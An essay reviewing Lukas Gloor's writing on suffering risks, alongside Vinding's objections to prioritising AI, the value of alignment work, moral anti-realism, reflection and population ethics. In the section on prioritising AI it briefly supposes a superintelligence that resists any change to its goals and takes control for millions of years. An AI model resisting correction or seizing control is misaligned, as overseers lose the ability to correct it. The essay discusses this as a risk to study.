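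Preventing a catastrophe also means that no new civilisation has to be rebuilt afterwards. Gloor thinks a rebuilt civilisation would probably handle s-risks worse than ours would, perhaps because of worse values or fiercer arms races. But prevention also makes space colonisation more likely. He tentatively concludes that this matters more, so preventing these catastrophes may be slightly bad from a purely downside-focused perspective.

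His figures give this conclusion little support. Let *s* be the chance that our civilisation causes astronomical suffering, *s′* the chance that a rebuilt one does, and *r* the chance of recovery. Preventing a catastrophe makes astronomical suffering more likely only if *s* is greater than *r* × *s′*. For this to hold, the rebuilt civilisation must be less than 1.25 times as dangerous as ours if *r* is 80%, and less than about 1.08 times if *r* is 93%. A rebuilt civilisation that was 30% more dangerous would reverse his conclusion at either end of his range, and nobody can estimate the danger that precisely.

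He is somewhat more confident that, on the same narrow view, it would be bad to do something whose only effect was to make recovery after a collapse more likely. Real projects rarely have only that effect. Emergency foods, for example, might only speed up a recovery that would have happened anyway, or let it start from a better position. He considers it clear that none of this work looks promising as a way of preventing s-risks.

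Gloor says explicitly that downside-focused people should not increase extinction risks. He thinks morality includes duties towards other people as well as concern for suffering, and most people want humanity to continue. Many who study population ethics also adopt views that strongly oppose extinction. He therefore regards reducing extinction risk as part of a fair compromise, in which others should put some effort into preventing s-risks in return.

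He also warns that sabotage could set even people with the same values against each other. Two altruists might both think creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering, but one is optimistic about the future and the other has become pessimistic after reading some new arguments. If the pessimist felt entitled to undermine the optimist's work, then any disagreement about the facts could start a fight, when cooperation would serve both of them better.

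### Leaving the decision to future generations

Some effective altruists argue that preventing extinction should come first even for people who give upside-focused views a credence of only 1–20%. They reason that future generations will know more about ethics, so people today should make sure there are future generations and let them decide. If those generations conclude that suffering matters most, they can colonise space very carefully or not at all. Philosophers and economists call the benefit of keeping choices open "option value".

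Gloor thinks acting on this argument would reduce suffering only in the futures that least need it. If wise and open-minded altruists control the future, they will already have avoided most bad outcomes. Most expected suffering comes from futures in which things go wrong before such people can decide anything. If, for example, 95% of expected suffering lies in those futures, a careful decision by wise successors could prevent at most the remaining 5%.

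Gloor still gives option value some weight, because future generations might find risks that remain even after careful reflection, or discover that failing to relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe matters more than anyone now thinks. These considerations are important for someone who finds upside-focused views reasonably plausible, but a small credence in those views isn't enough to make preventing extinction the top priority.

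In 2018 Gloor treated choices like this as a problem of moral uncertainty, an idea he later criticised. He preferred to settle them with an imagined parliament in which each moral view gets seats according to its plausibility. He argued that following whichever view has more at stake would predictably favour upside-focused views in almost every decision.

### Vinding's objections to putting AI first

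Gloor's case for concentrating on AI appears in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Like his 2023 list of design levers, the paper focuses on things people can influence now that will still shape events much later. The framers of the US Constitution had this kind of influence. So did the founders of the League of Nations, which failed to prevent a second world war but contributed to the United Nations charter.

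A superintelligence might stay in control for millions of years, because it would judge any proposed change to its goals by its current goals and so would usually resist it. It would also be likely to colonise space for resources, which makes the stakes as high as they can be. Without such an AI, Gloor expects the effects of today's good work to fade as societies change or collapse. He does not conclude that everyone should do technical research, since spreading concern for suffering could also help, particularly among the people likely to choose an AI's goals.

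Magnus Vinding, who shares Gloor's aim of reducing suffering, responds to him almost paragraph by paragraph in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that Gloor uses "intelligence" in two senses, defining it as the ability to achieve goals but relying mostly on evidence about cognitive skill. If everyone woke up with an IQ of 200, power stations would produce no more energy than the day before. Building better computers also depends on mining, transport and manufacturing, which clever software can speed up only to a limited extent.

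Vinding therefore finds it very unlikely that one AI could overpower the rest of civilisation, which would have advanced software of its own. He also doubts that a system with so many abilities would keep serving a single fixed goal, since humans have many competing drives.

Some of this is now out of date. Vinding was writing when the most impressive AIs played chess and Go, and he expected machines to overtake people gradually, one skill at a time. He listed meaningful conversation among the things computers could not do, but language models now converse fluently, write software and do many other tasks. His doubt that one system would leave all others far behind has held up better, since several companies have models of similar ability.

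To show how much the disagreement matters, Vinding breaks Gloor's argument into eight steps and multiplies their probabilities. The whole scenario has a probability of 0.77 with numbers meant to represent Gloor's confidence, and about 0.00000004 with numbers closer to Vinding's own. Someone who gives every step 75% gets 0.75⁸, or about 10%. As Vinding says, the individual numbers are more or less arbitrary. A 10% chance of astronomical suffering would also still be an enormous risk.

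The calculation therefore matters less than another of Vinding's objections, that humans could colonise space too, with equally fast ships and equally efficient computers. A growth race between the United States and China might spread beyond Earth with terrible results. Vinding thinks this is considerably more likely than colonisation by a rogue AI. If he is right, the size of the stakes gives no special reason to concentrate on AI. He would put more effort into widening people's moral concern, which could help whoever ends up in control. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, also allows for causes of astronomical suffering other than AI, since he distinguishes side effects of large projects, deliberate harm and processes that no agent directs.

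Gloor's definition of AI partly answers this, because it covers any future in which the dominant force is an outgrowth of information technology, including many interacting systems. Vinding replies that "focus on AI" then means little more than "focus on the long-term future". In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, he adds that the phrase could even describe people who stay in power while gradually upgrading their own brains, and that it is compatible with many different priorities.

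The 2018 post depends less on a single AI taking over, because it also considers futures in which humans colonise space without superintelligence and futures in which several AIs compete. Gloor suspects that competition could produce especially large numbers of suffering subroutines, because systems that must constantly predict their rivals and react under pressure may need abilities connected with sentience. In 2023 he also granted that society's values may be easier to influence than AI, and that influencing them takes less technical skill. But he added that values will shape the far future only if humans stay in control of it. How much weight to give AI therefore depends largely on how likely humans are to lose control, and on whether anyone can affect what happens if they do.

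### Whether alignment work helps

Even if AI deserves priority, alignment research could either reduce or increase suffering, and Gloor gives reasons for both in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*. An AI that cared about suffering would accept small losses of efficiency to avoid it, for example by running fewer or less detailed simulations or building robots that are happy most of the time. Successful alignment could therefore prevent most of the suffering in a future run by AI. But alignment research also makes near misses more likely, and an AI that cares about suffering is vulnerable to extortion.

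Gloor thought alignment work was roughly neutral or slightly positive when researchers pay little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive when they take care to avoid them. He expected many researchers to take this care anyway, because keeping an AI correctable and buying time to think are sensible whether the goal is to reach utopia or to avoid dystopia. He was even more positive about AI policy that prevents arms races and rushed development.

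Gloor expected the overlap to hold as long as researchers did not feel strong pressure from the prospect that superintelligence would arrive soon. Under such pressure, a team might have to choose between the method most likely to succeed and the one least likely to fail horribly. The "slightly positive" verdict also depends on two large, uncertain and opposing effects, so it could become negative if near misses were modestly more likely or modestly worse.

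### A joint portfolio

By 2023 Gloor thought this question mattered less than it seemed. He expected AI companies to try to align their systems even if every altruistic researcher stopped working on alignment. The effect of additional alignment work on s-risks is therefore hard to determine, and probably smaller than the effect of measures aimed directly at s-risks. He proposed that people concerned with the long-term future judge their projects as a portfolio, with some people working on alignment and others on preventing s-risks, so that together they make a good future more likely and reduce s-risks overall.

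People with different values have reason to accept this arrangement. Gloor compares those who want a vast future population to parents who want many children. Such parents may pursue their goal, but they have a responsibility to take reasonable precautions against any of their children ending up miserable. He also appeals to a simple rule of cooperation, which is to help others achieve what they value when doing so requires little sacrifice.

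Gloor wanted alignment researchers to do part of the s-risk work. The first people to study s-risks had chosen the subject because of their moral views, and few had specialised in how AI systems work. The most promising measures now seemed to depend on the design and training of those systems, which alignment researchers understand better. He mainly addressed researchers who like to think about how the future might unfold, especially any who already had ideas for reducing s-risks. Even someone who expects alignment to fail could contribute by making the resulting AI less likely to cause suffering.

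The portfolio reduces s-risks overall only if the direct measures work, and Gloor acknowledged how uncertain that is. People working on s-risks have to predict what happens after superintelligence arrives, which is far beyond what forecasters have shown they can do. He thought it might be too early to design specific safeguards, and that alignment researchers might contribute most for now by noticing when such safeguards become feasible. Until then, the proposal is mostly a plan for dividing the work, and the reasons to worry about near misses remain.

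*Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson 2025) considers astronomical suffering, extinction and the failure to create positive value together, partly because measures against one may increase another. Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause* applies similar reasoning to campaigns for halting AI development. He argues that even if a pause is desirable and achievable, people should ask what else they could do with the same effort. One alternative he suggests is the work on worst-case AI safety that Gloor called for in 2016.

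## The case against objective morality, and how to reason without it

Whether preventing suffering should come first depends partly on one's moral view, and Gloor thinks such views can contain mistakes even if anti-realism is true. He compares morality to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. Someone who sees the duck can say false things about it, such as that its beak is fully closed, but there is no point in asking whether the drawing is really a duck. For the same reason, he resists comparing anti-realism to atheism, since anti-realists can keep working out what they think about ethics, whereas atheists stop trying to work out what God is like.

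### Two kinds of moral realism

Philosophers call many positions moral realism, and Gloor argues only against those that would change what people do. Peter Railton, for example, holds that what is good for a person is what they would want if fully informed, and that morality concerns what is good for everyone from an impartial standpoint. Gloor finds this reasonable but too vague to settle much, since it leaves open whether creating happy people is good.

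One form of realism that would matter in practice is irreducible normativity, the idea that there are facts about what one ought to do that nobody can explain in other terms. Parfit's example is that we always have a reason to want to avoid agony, regardless of what we actually desire.

The other is a form of naturalism, the view that moral facts are ordinary facts about the world. Gloor would accept it if all philosophically sophisticated reasoners, under ideal conditions, reached largely the same detailed account of what it means to do good for others. Those conditions would include any help the reasoners could coherently ask for, even a well-intentioned superintelligent adviser. Their account would have to cover which beings matter, what makes a life go well and whether to create new lives.

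Nobody can run this test today. Gloor expects it to fail because thoughtful people have long held incompatible theories that are each coherent and appealing. Their disagreement is weak evidence about what people with much better information and more time would conclude. A realist could also reject the test and say that even ideal reasoners might miss some moral truths.

### Evolution and the meaning of "ought"

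Natural selection shaped people's moral intuitions, and the philosopher Sharon Street argues that this is a problem for belief in irreducible moral facts. If the facts have no connection with our intuitions, the intuitions could match them only by luck. If there is a connection, it needs explaining, because natural selection favors survival and reproduction, not moral accuracy. A realist might reply that knowing moral facts helped our ancestors survive, but then the facts would have to affect brains in ways that scientists could presumably describe, so they would no longer be irreducible. Gloor doesn't consider the evolutionary argument decisive. It also doesn't count against naturalism, since it is easy to see why evolution would lead animals to value pleasure.

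His other argument is about how words get their meaning. Suppose people have "super-reasons" to do certain things, but nobody knows which. One might be a reason to clap one's hands three times every Friday. Gloor sees no point in caring about super-reasons, because they share nothing with ordinary morality except the label "ought". Realists avoid this problem by giving examples, usually ones that hardly anyone disputes, such as the reason to avoid agony. But anti-realists want to avoid agony too, and such examples don't show how to decide disputed cases like abortion.

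People will extend the examples in different ways. A child who has only seen games with a single winner may not count a cooperative puzzle as a game, while another child does, and no further fact decides between them. By contrast, someone who understands basic chemistry can use the formula "H₂O" to tell snowflakes from dry ice without having seen either. Gloor thinks moral philosophers have no equivalent of the chemistry.

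Parfit held that "reason" is a basic concept, which people grasp by thinking thoughts that use it. Someone who believes they have grasped it will not mind being unable to define it. Other realists argue that without irreducible reasons, no belief is justified, including anti-realism. Gloor replies that people can still hold beliefs to standards they accept, such as logical consistency and agreement with observation. A realist will ask what justifies those standards, so each side relies on its own idea of justification. Gloor admits he has not refuted every version of irreducible normativity, but he thinks the most attractive ones resemble naturalism and depend on the same hope of convergence.

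### Betting on realism

Someone who finds irreducible normativity unlikely might still think it safest to act as if it were real. In *Why the Irreducible Normativity Wager (Mostly) Fails*, Gloor (2020) builds this wager from an argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer. Huemer argues that if a fact would give you a reason to do something, even a small probability of that fact gives you some reason to do it. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that moral reasons exist, and that they would favour giving the price of a new watch to charity. You then have a weak reason to give, though your reasons for buying the watch may outweigh it.

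The wager adds the much stronger assumption that actions matter infinitely more if irreducible reasons exist. Several effective altruists described this assumption to Gloor in conversation. If it holds, even a 1% chance that such reasons exist outweighs everything else. With a finite difference, it might not. If actions mattered ten times as much, the 1% chance would have a weight of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, against 0.99 for the alternative. Gloor doesn't dispute finite versions of the wager.

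He objects that the infinite version begs the question. There is no neutral scale for comparing how much actions matter if irreducible reasons exist and if they don't, so anyone who says "infinitely more" has already adopted the realist's scale. An anti-realist can regard losing what they care about as the worst thing that could happen.

Gloor finds two further objections forceful but not decisive. Tomasik points out that if irreducible reasons are incoherent, like a square circle, nobody can make an informed guess about which actions they favour. But in one survey 56.4% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards some form of moral realism, so a modest person might allow that they could be the confused one. The philosopher William MacAskill notes that anti-realism gives actions no objective value at all, rather than a value of zero, so any calculation that includes it has an undefined result.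 One reader suggested avoiding the calculation by choosing whatever some theories favour and none oppose, but conceded that this rule is useless to anyone who gives even a tiny credence to a theory that opposes the action.

The wager works for people whose only goal is to follow irreducible reasons, whatever those turn out to be. Gloor calls this "metaethical fanaticism", and he had talked to two people who claimed to endorse it. He thinks most people who want to do the most good have something more specific in mind, and would lose interest if "doing the most good" turned out to mean collecting pebbles.

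### Moral uncertainty and confident realism

In *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension* (2022), Gloor reconsiders the idea of moral uncertainty, on which he had relied in 2018. He argues that people who are unsure what is right should not be confident that there is an objective answer. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. Moral realism matters in practice only if there is a moral reality, independent of anyone's attitudes, that settles disputed questions such as those in population ethics.
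2. Confidence that such a reality exists requires evidence that it reaches those questions.
3. Agreement on obvious cases, such as the wrongness of torturing innocent children, is not evidence of this, because anti-realists expect that agreement too.
4. Moral philosophers have no agreed method, like those of mathematics or chemistry, that would show that the disputed questions have answers before anyone finds them.
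5. The only remaining basis for confidence is a clear view of what the answers are.
6. People who are morally uncertain about these questions lack that clear view.
7. They should therefore either be uncertain about moral realism as well or reject it.

A realist might compare morality to a big grey animal behind some bushes. You can be sure an animal is there even if you can't tell whether it is an elephant, a hippo or a rhino. Early chemists and mathematicians perhaps had this kind of partial view of their subjects, but Gloor doubts it. A cave dweller who thought about "counting and things related to it" had not yet picked out mathematics as we know it, because that description leaves open whether geometry or imaginary numbers belong. Gloor suggests that in ethics there may be nothing more definite behind the vague outline.

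This is a good answer to the analogy, but premise 5 still looks too strong. Suppose psychologists studied a hundred old moral disputes and found that people who reflected for longer, under better conditions, came to agree on ninety-five of them. We could then reasonably expect agreement on population ethics too, without knowing what people would agree on. Someone who relied on this evidence could be a confident realist and still be morally uncertain. Gloor says that arguments for convergence could persuade him of realism. He doesn't think the existing ones succeed, but in that case the tension comes from the current lack of evidence, and better evidence could remove it.

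One reader objected that moral uncertainty doesn't require realism, because a person can also be unsure whether there are any moral truths. Gloor agreed. He was arguing against confident realism, and he complained that "moral uncertainty" doesn't make clear what people are uncertain about.

### Choosing life goals

Gloor starts instead from what people want their lives to be about. A life goal, for him, is something a person wants for its own sake and pursues strategically. They look for better ways to achieve it, act on it in every part of life and try not to drift away from it. A doctor who works hard to save patients but never thinks about saving lives outside the hospital has only what Gloor calls a life plan. People don't need to have life goals, which can give life meaning but also make it more stressful.

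He thinks people choose life goals much as they choose careers. Someone deciding whether to go skiing or stay home for the weekend imagines both options, and may redescribe them until one feels right, so that "cold and tired" becomes "a chance to build resilience". People choose whether to be a novelist, a social worker or a Navy SEAL in the same way, but with more at stake, and no career is right for everyone. A life goal is an even bigger commitment. For example, people who want to live for a billion years have to treat the next few decades mainly as a time to avoid dying. Some would enjoy living that way, while others would find it spoiled the life they have.

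This is a plausible description of how people settle on goals, but it doesn't show that their goals cannot be mistaken. People also form their beliefs about physics in different ways, and those beliefs can still be wrong. Gloor acknowledges that he offers no direct argument here about what anyone should value, so the framework depends on his case against realism.

Some life goals are moral. For example, some people decide to devote their lives to doing good after being convinced by the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that if you would save a child drowning in front of you, you should also help children dying far away. But "doing good" is under-defined, like "athletic fitness". A sprinter and a marathon runner are both fit, although they train for different things. Someone who has always wanted to be fit can aim for either or remain undecided, and learning that other athletes train for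 sprints gives a committed marathon runner no reason to stop.

A realist could reply that doing good means giving everyone whatever they want. Gloor thinks this view, preference utilitarianism, is useful but incomplete. People have conflicting and half-formed wishes, so someone must decide which ones count. The view also treats a self-absorbed person's wish to rule their own planet the same as an activist's wish to reduce animal suffering, even though fulfilling the activist's wish might not improve her own life. Gloor therefore sees preference utilitarianism as closer to a rule for cooperation than to an account of caring for others.

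Anti-realism also changes how much to learn from disagreement. If realism is true, disagreement with careful thinkers suggests you have made a mistake. If realism is false, Gloor advises moving towards the views of careful thinkers who share your most fundamental intuitions. This advice could become an excuse for ignoring critics, although he limits it to intuitions you would give up only if you had to.

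### How long to reflect

An anti-realist can still be wrong about what Gloor calls their "idealized values", meaning what they would value if they were perfectly wise and informed. In *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* (2022), he imagines how someone might find these values by visiting a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent AI adviser that knows many schools of philosophy. The visitor could run copies of themselves in virtual reality, for example to see what they would value if they had been born with a different gender or read the same philosophers in a different order. At the end, they would give the adviser a precise statement of their values.

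Setting this up requires many decisions that would affect the result. Years alone might make the visitor lonely, but companions would influence their views. The outside world would be paused, so the visitor would not feel the desperation that leads some people to altruism. They might also lose centuries to simulated pleasures, or be persuaded by an argument only because it exploits a quirk of the human mind. If small changes in the setup would lead the same person to very different values, their idealized values are under-defined.

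Gloor draws here on Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values*, which examines the view that what you should value depends on what an idealized version of you would value. Carlsmith raises problems of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. He concludes that your hypothetical selves cannot tell you what to value unless you choose to let them.

Gloor thinks there is no single right time to stop reflecting and commit to a view. People who stop too early may not understand the alternatives, while those who wait for the answer to become obvious may never finish, since even a perfectly informed person might find several options equally defensible. Forming convictions early is reasonable for people who can explain rival views well enough to pass for their supporters, or who fear that a long reflection would corrupt values they care about.

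The possibility that all reasoners would reach the same moral views is a reason to keep reflecting, but Gloor thinks this reason is especially strong only for people without firm convictions, who lose little by waiting. Someone already committed to preventing suffering would risk that commitment by waiting. They care about suffering because of what it is like for those who suffer, and that reason doesn't depend on whether everyone else would come to agree.

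One reader saw no safe way to form convictions while so confused about subjects like consciousness, especially if future technology might make people much better at philosophy. The reader also asked what would stop the next persuasive argument from overturning a conviction. Gloor answered that having a conviction means little more than being very confident that you won't change your mind, and that people occasionally will. He agreed that questions about consciousness could wait. But people have to decide now how much of their lives to devote to others, and he doubted future discoveries would make that decision much easier.

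Gloor recommends his posts on life goals and reflection to alignment researchers who study human values, but doesn't say what they should do differently. One implication is that developers cannot avoid ethical choices by asking an AI to work out what people would want on reflection, because they would still have to decide who reflects, for how long, with whom and with how much help from AI. He also warns that an adviser trained to be neutral may not be neutral, and that it could mislead people if it wrongly believes it knows their values better than they do. Researchers could test for some of these problems by varying the reflection procedure and checking whether the answers change.

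### Creating new people

Later in 2022, Gloor applied these ideas to population ethics. Philosophers often begin with an axiology, a theory of what is valuable in itself, and then ask how to bring about more of what is valuable. Gloor instead follows the philosopher Johann Frick, who holds that well-being matters because people matter, and not the other way round. Frick compares creating people to making promises. It is good to keep a promise you have made, but that is no reason to make more. The philosopher David Heyd asks in what sense the new world is good when God, in Genesis, finds it "very good". Gloor thinks it can be good for God or for the people in it, but not good independently of anyone's interests.

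When everyone affected already exists, it is fairly clear how to respect their interests. It is less clear when we create people, because how many interests there will be, and what they will be, is still open. No policy can do the best for both a possible person who would want the best chance of a happy life and accept some risk of a bad one, and another who wouldn't mind never existing and would want only to avoid a bad life.

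Suppose settlers could fill an empty galaxy with a million people, of whom 990,000 would be happy and 10,000 miserable. Gloor considers all three of the following views defensible:

- Someone with a person-affecting view focuses on people who exist or will exist anyway. They would ask whether those people want the new civilisation. The happiness of the 990,000 is not in itself a reason to create them.
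- A totalist gives possible people equal weight and listens to those who would be glad to exist. If a happy life counts as +1 and a miserable one as −*k*, the total is 990,000 − 10,000*k*. The totalist goes ahead if *k* is below 99.
- An anti-natalist also gives possible people equal weight, but listens to those who would not mind never existing. They would leave the galaxy empty, because nobody would miss the happiness and 10,000 people would avoid misery.

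Gloor says the choice between these views belongs to "ambitious morality", which is for people who want to do the most altruistic thing. "Minimal morality" applies to everyone and amounts to not being a jerk. He compares it to respecting the democratic process while caring a great deal about one's own party's policies. Minimal morality forbids creating minds that will wish they had never been born, or placing new minds in poor conditions when better ones would be easy to provide. If the settlers could easily prevent the 10,000 miserable lives, they would have to do so, whichever view they held. Giving miserable people such a strong wish to live that they never complained would not satisfy this requirement. An anti-natalist may not kill existing people to prevent future suffering, and a totalist may not make an existing happy population worse off to make room for more people, unless enough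 of its members agree.

What minimal morality requires is less clear if the settlers cannot prevent the misery. Gloor makes an exception for people who act on a defensible view of what is best for possible people, which seems to allow the totalist to go ahead. He also thinks parents may have as many children as they want, provided the children are happy in expectation. Each of the million new people has a 99% chance of being happy, so the plan also seems to pass that test. Yet the settlers know that about 10,000 of the new people will have good reason to complain. Gloor gives no rule for when those complaints should rule out the plan, although this is the kind of case that matters most for s-risks.

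Gloor's approach helps with a problem that was left unsolved in 2016. If we are neutral about creating happy people, we have no reason to create happier ones instead. Gloor now replies that people with a person-affecting view have chosen to put existing people first, so they aren't trying to say what would be best for new people.

A related puzzle, the non-identity problem, is harder for him. Suppose a couple could have a child now or wait and have a different, healthier child. The child born now could not complain, because waiting would have meant never existing. Gloor suggests treating the two possible children as a group who don't know which of them will be born. On this view, both would prefer that the couple have the healthier child. He isn't fully satisfied with this answer.

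A reader asked how far minimal morality extends, suggesting that if ignoring a drowning child makes someone a jerk, ignoring future generations might too. Gloor agreed about the child. But he thought that requiring people to create future generations, whatever people alive today want, would bring back the idea that some things are valuable in themselves. He instead offered an indirect reason to consider future generations, which is that many people alive today care deeply about humanity's future, and others should respect that when they can do so with little sacrifice. This reason would weaken if living people cared less.
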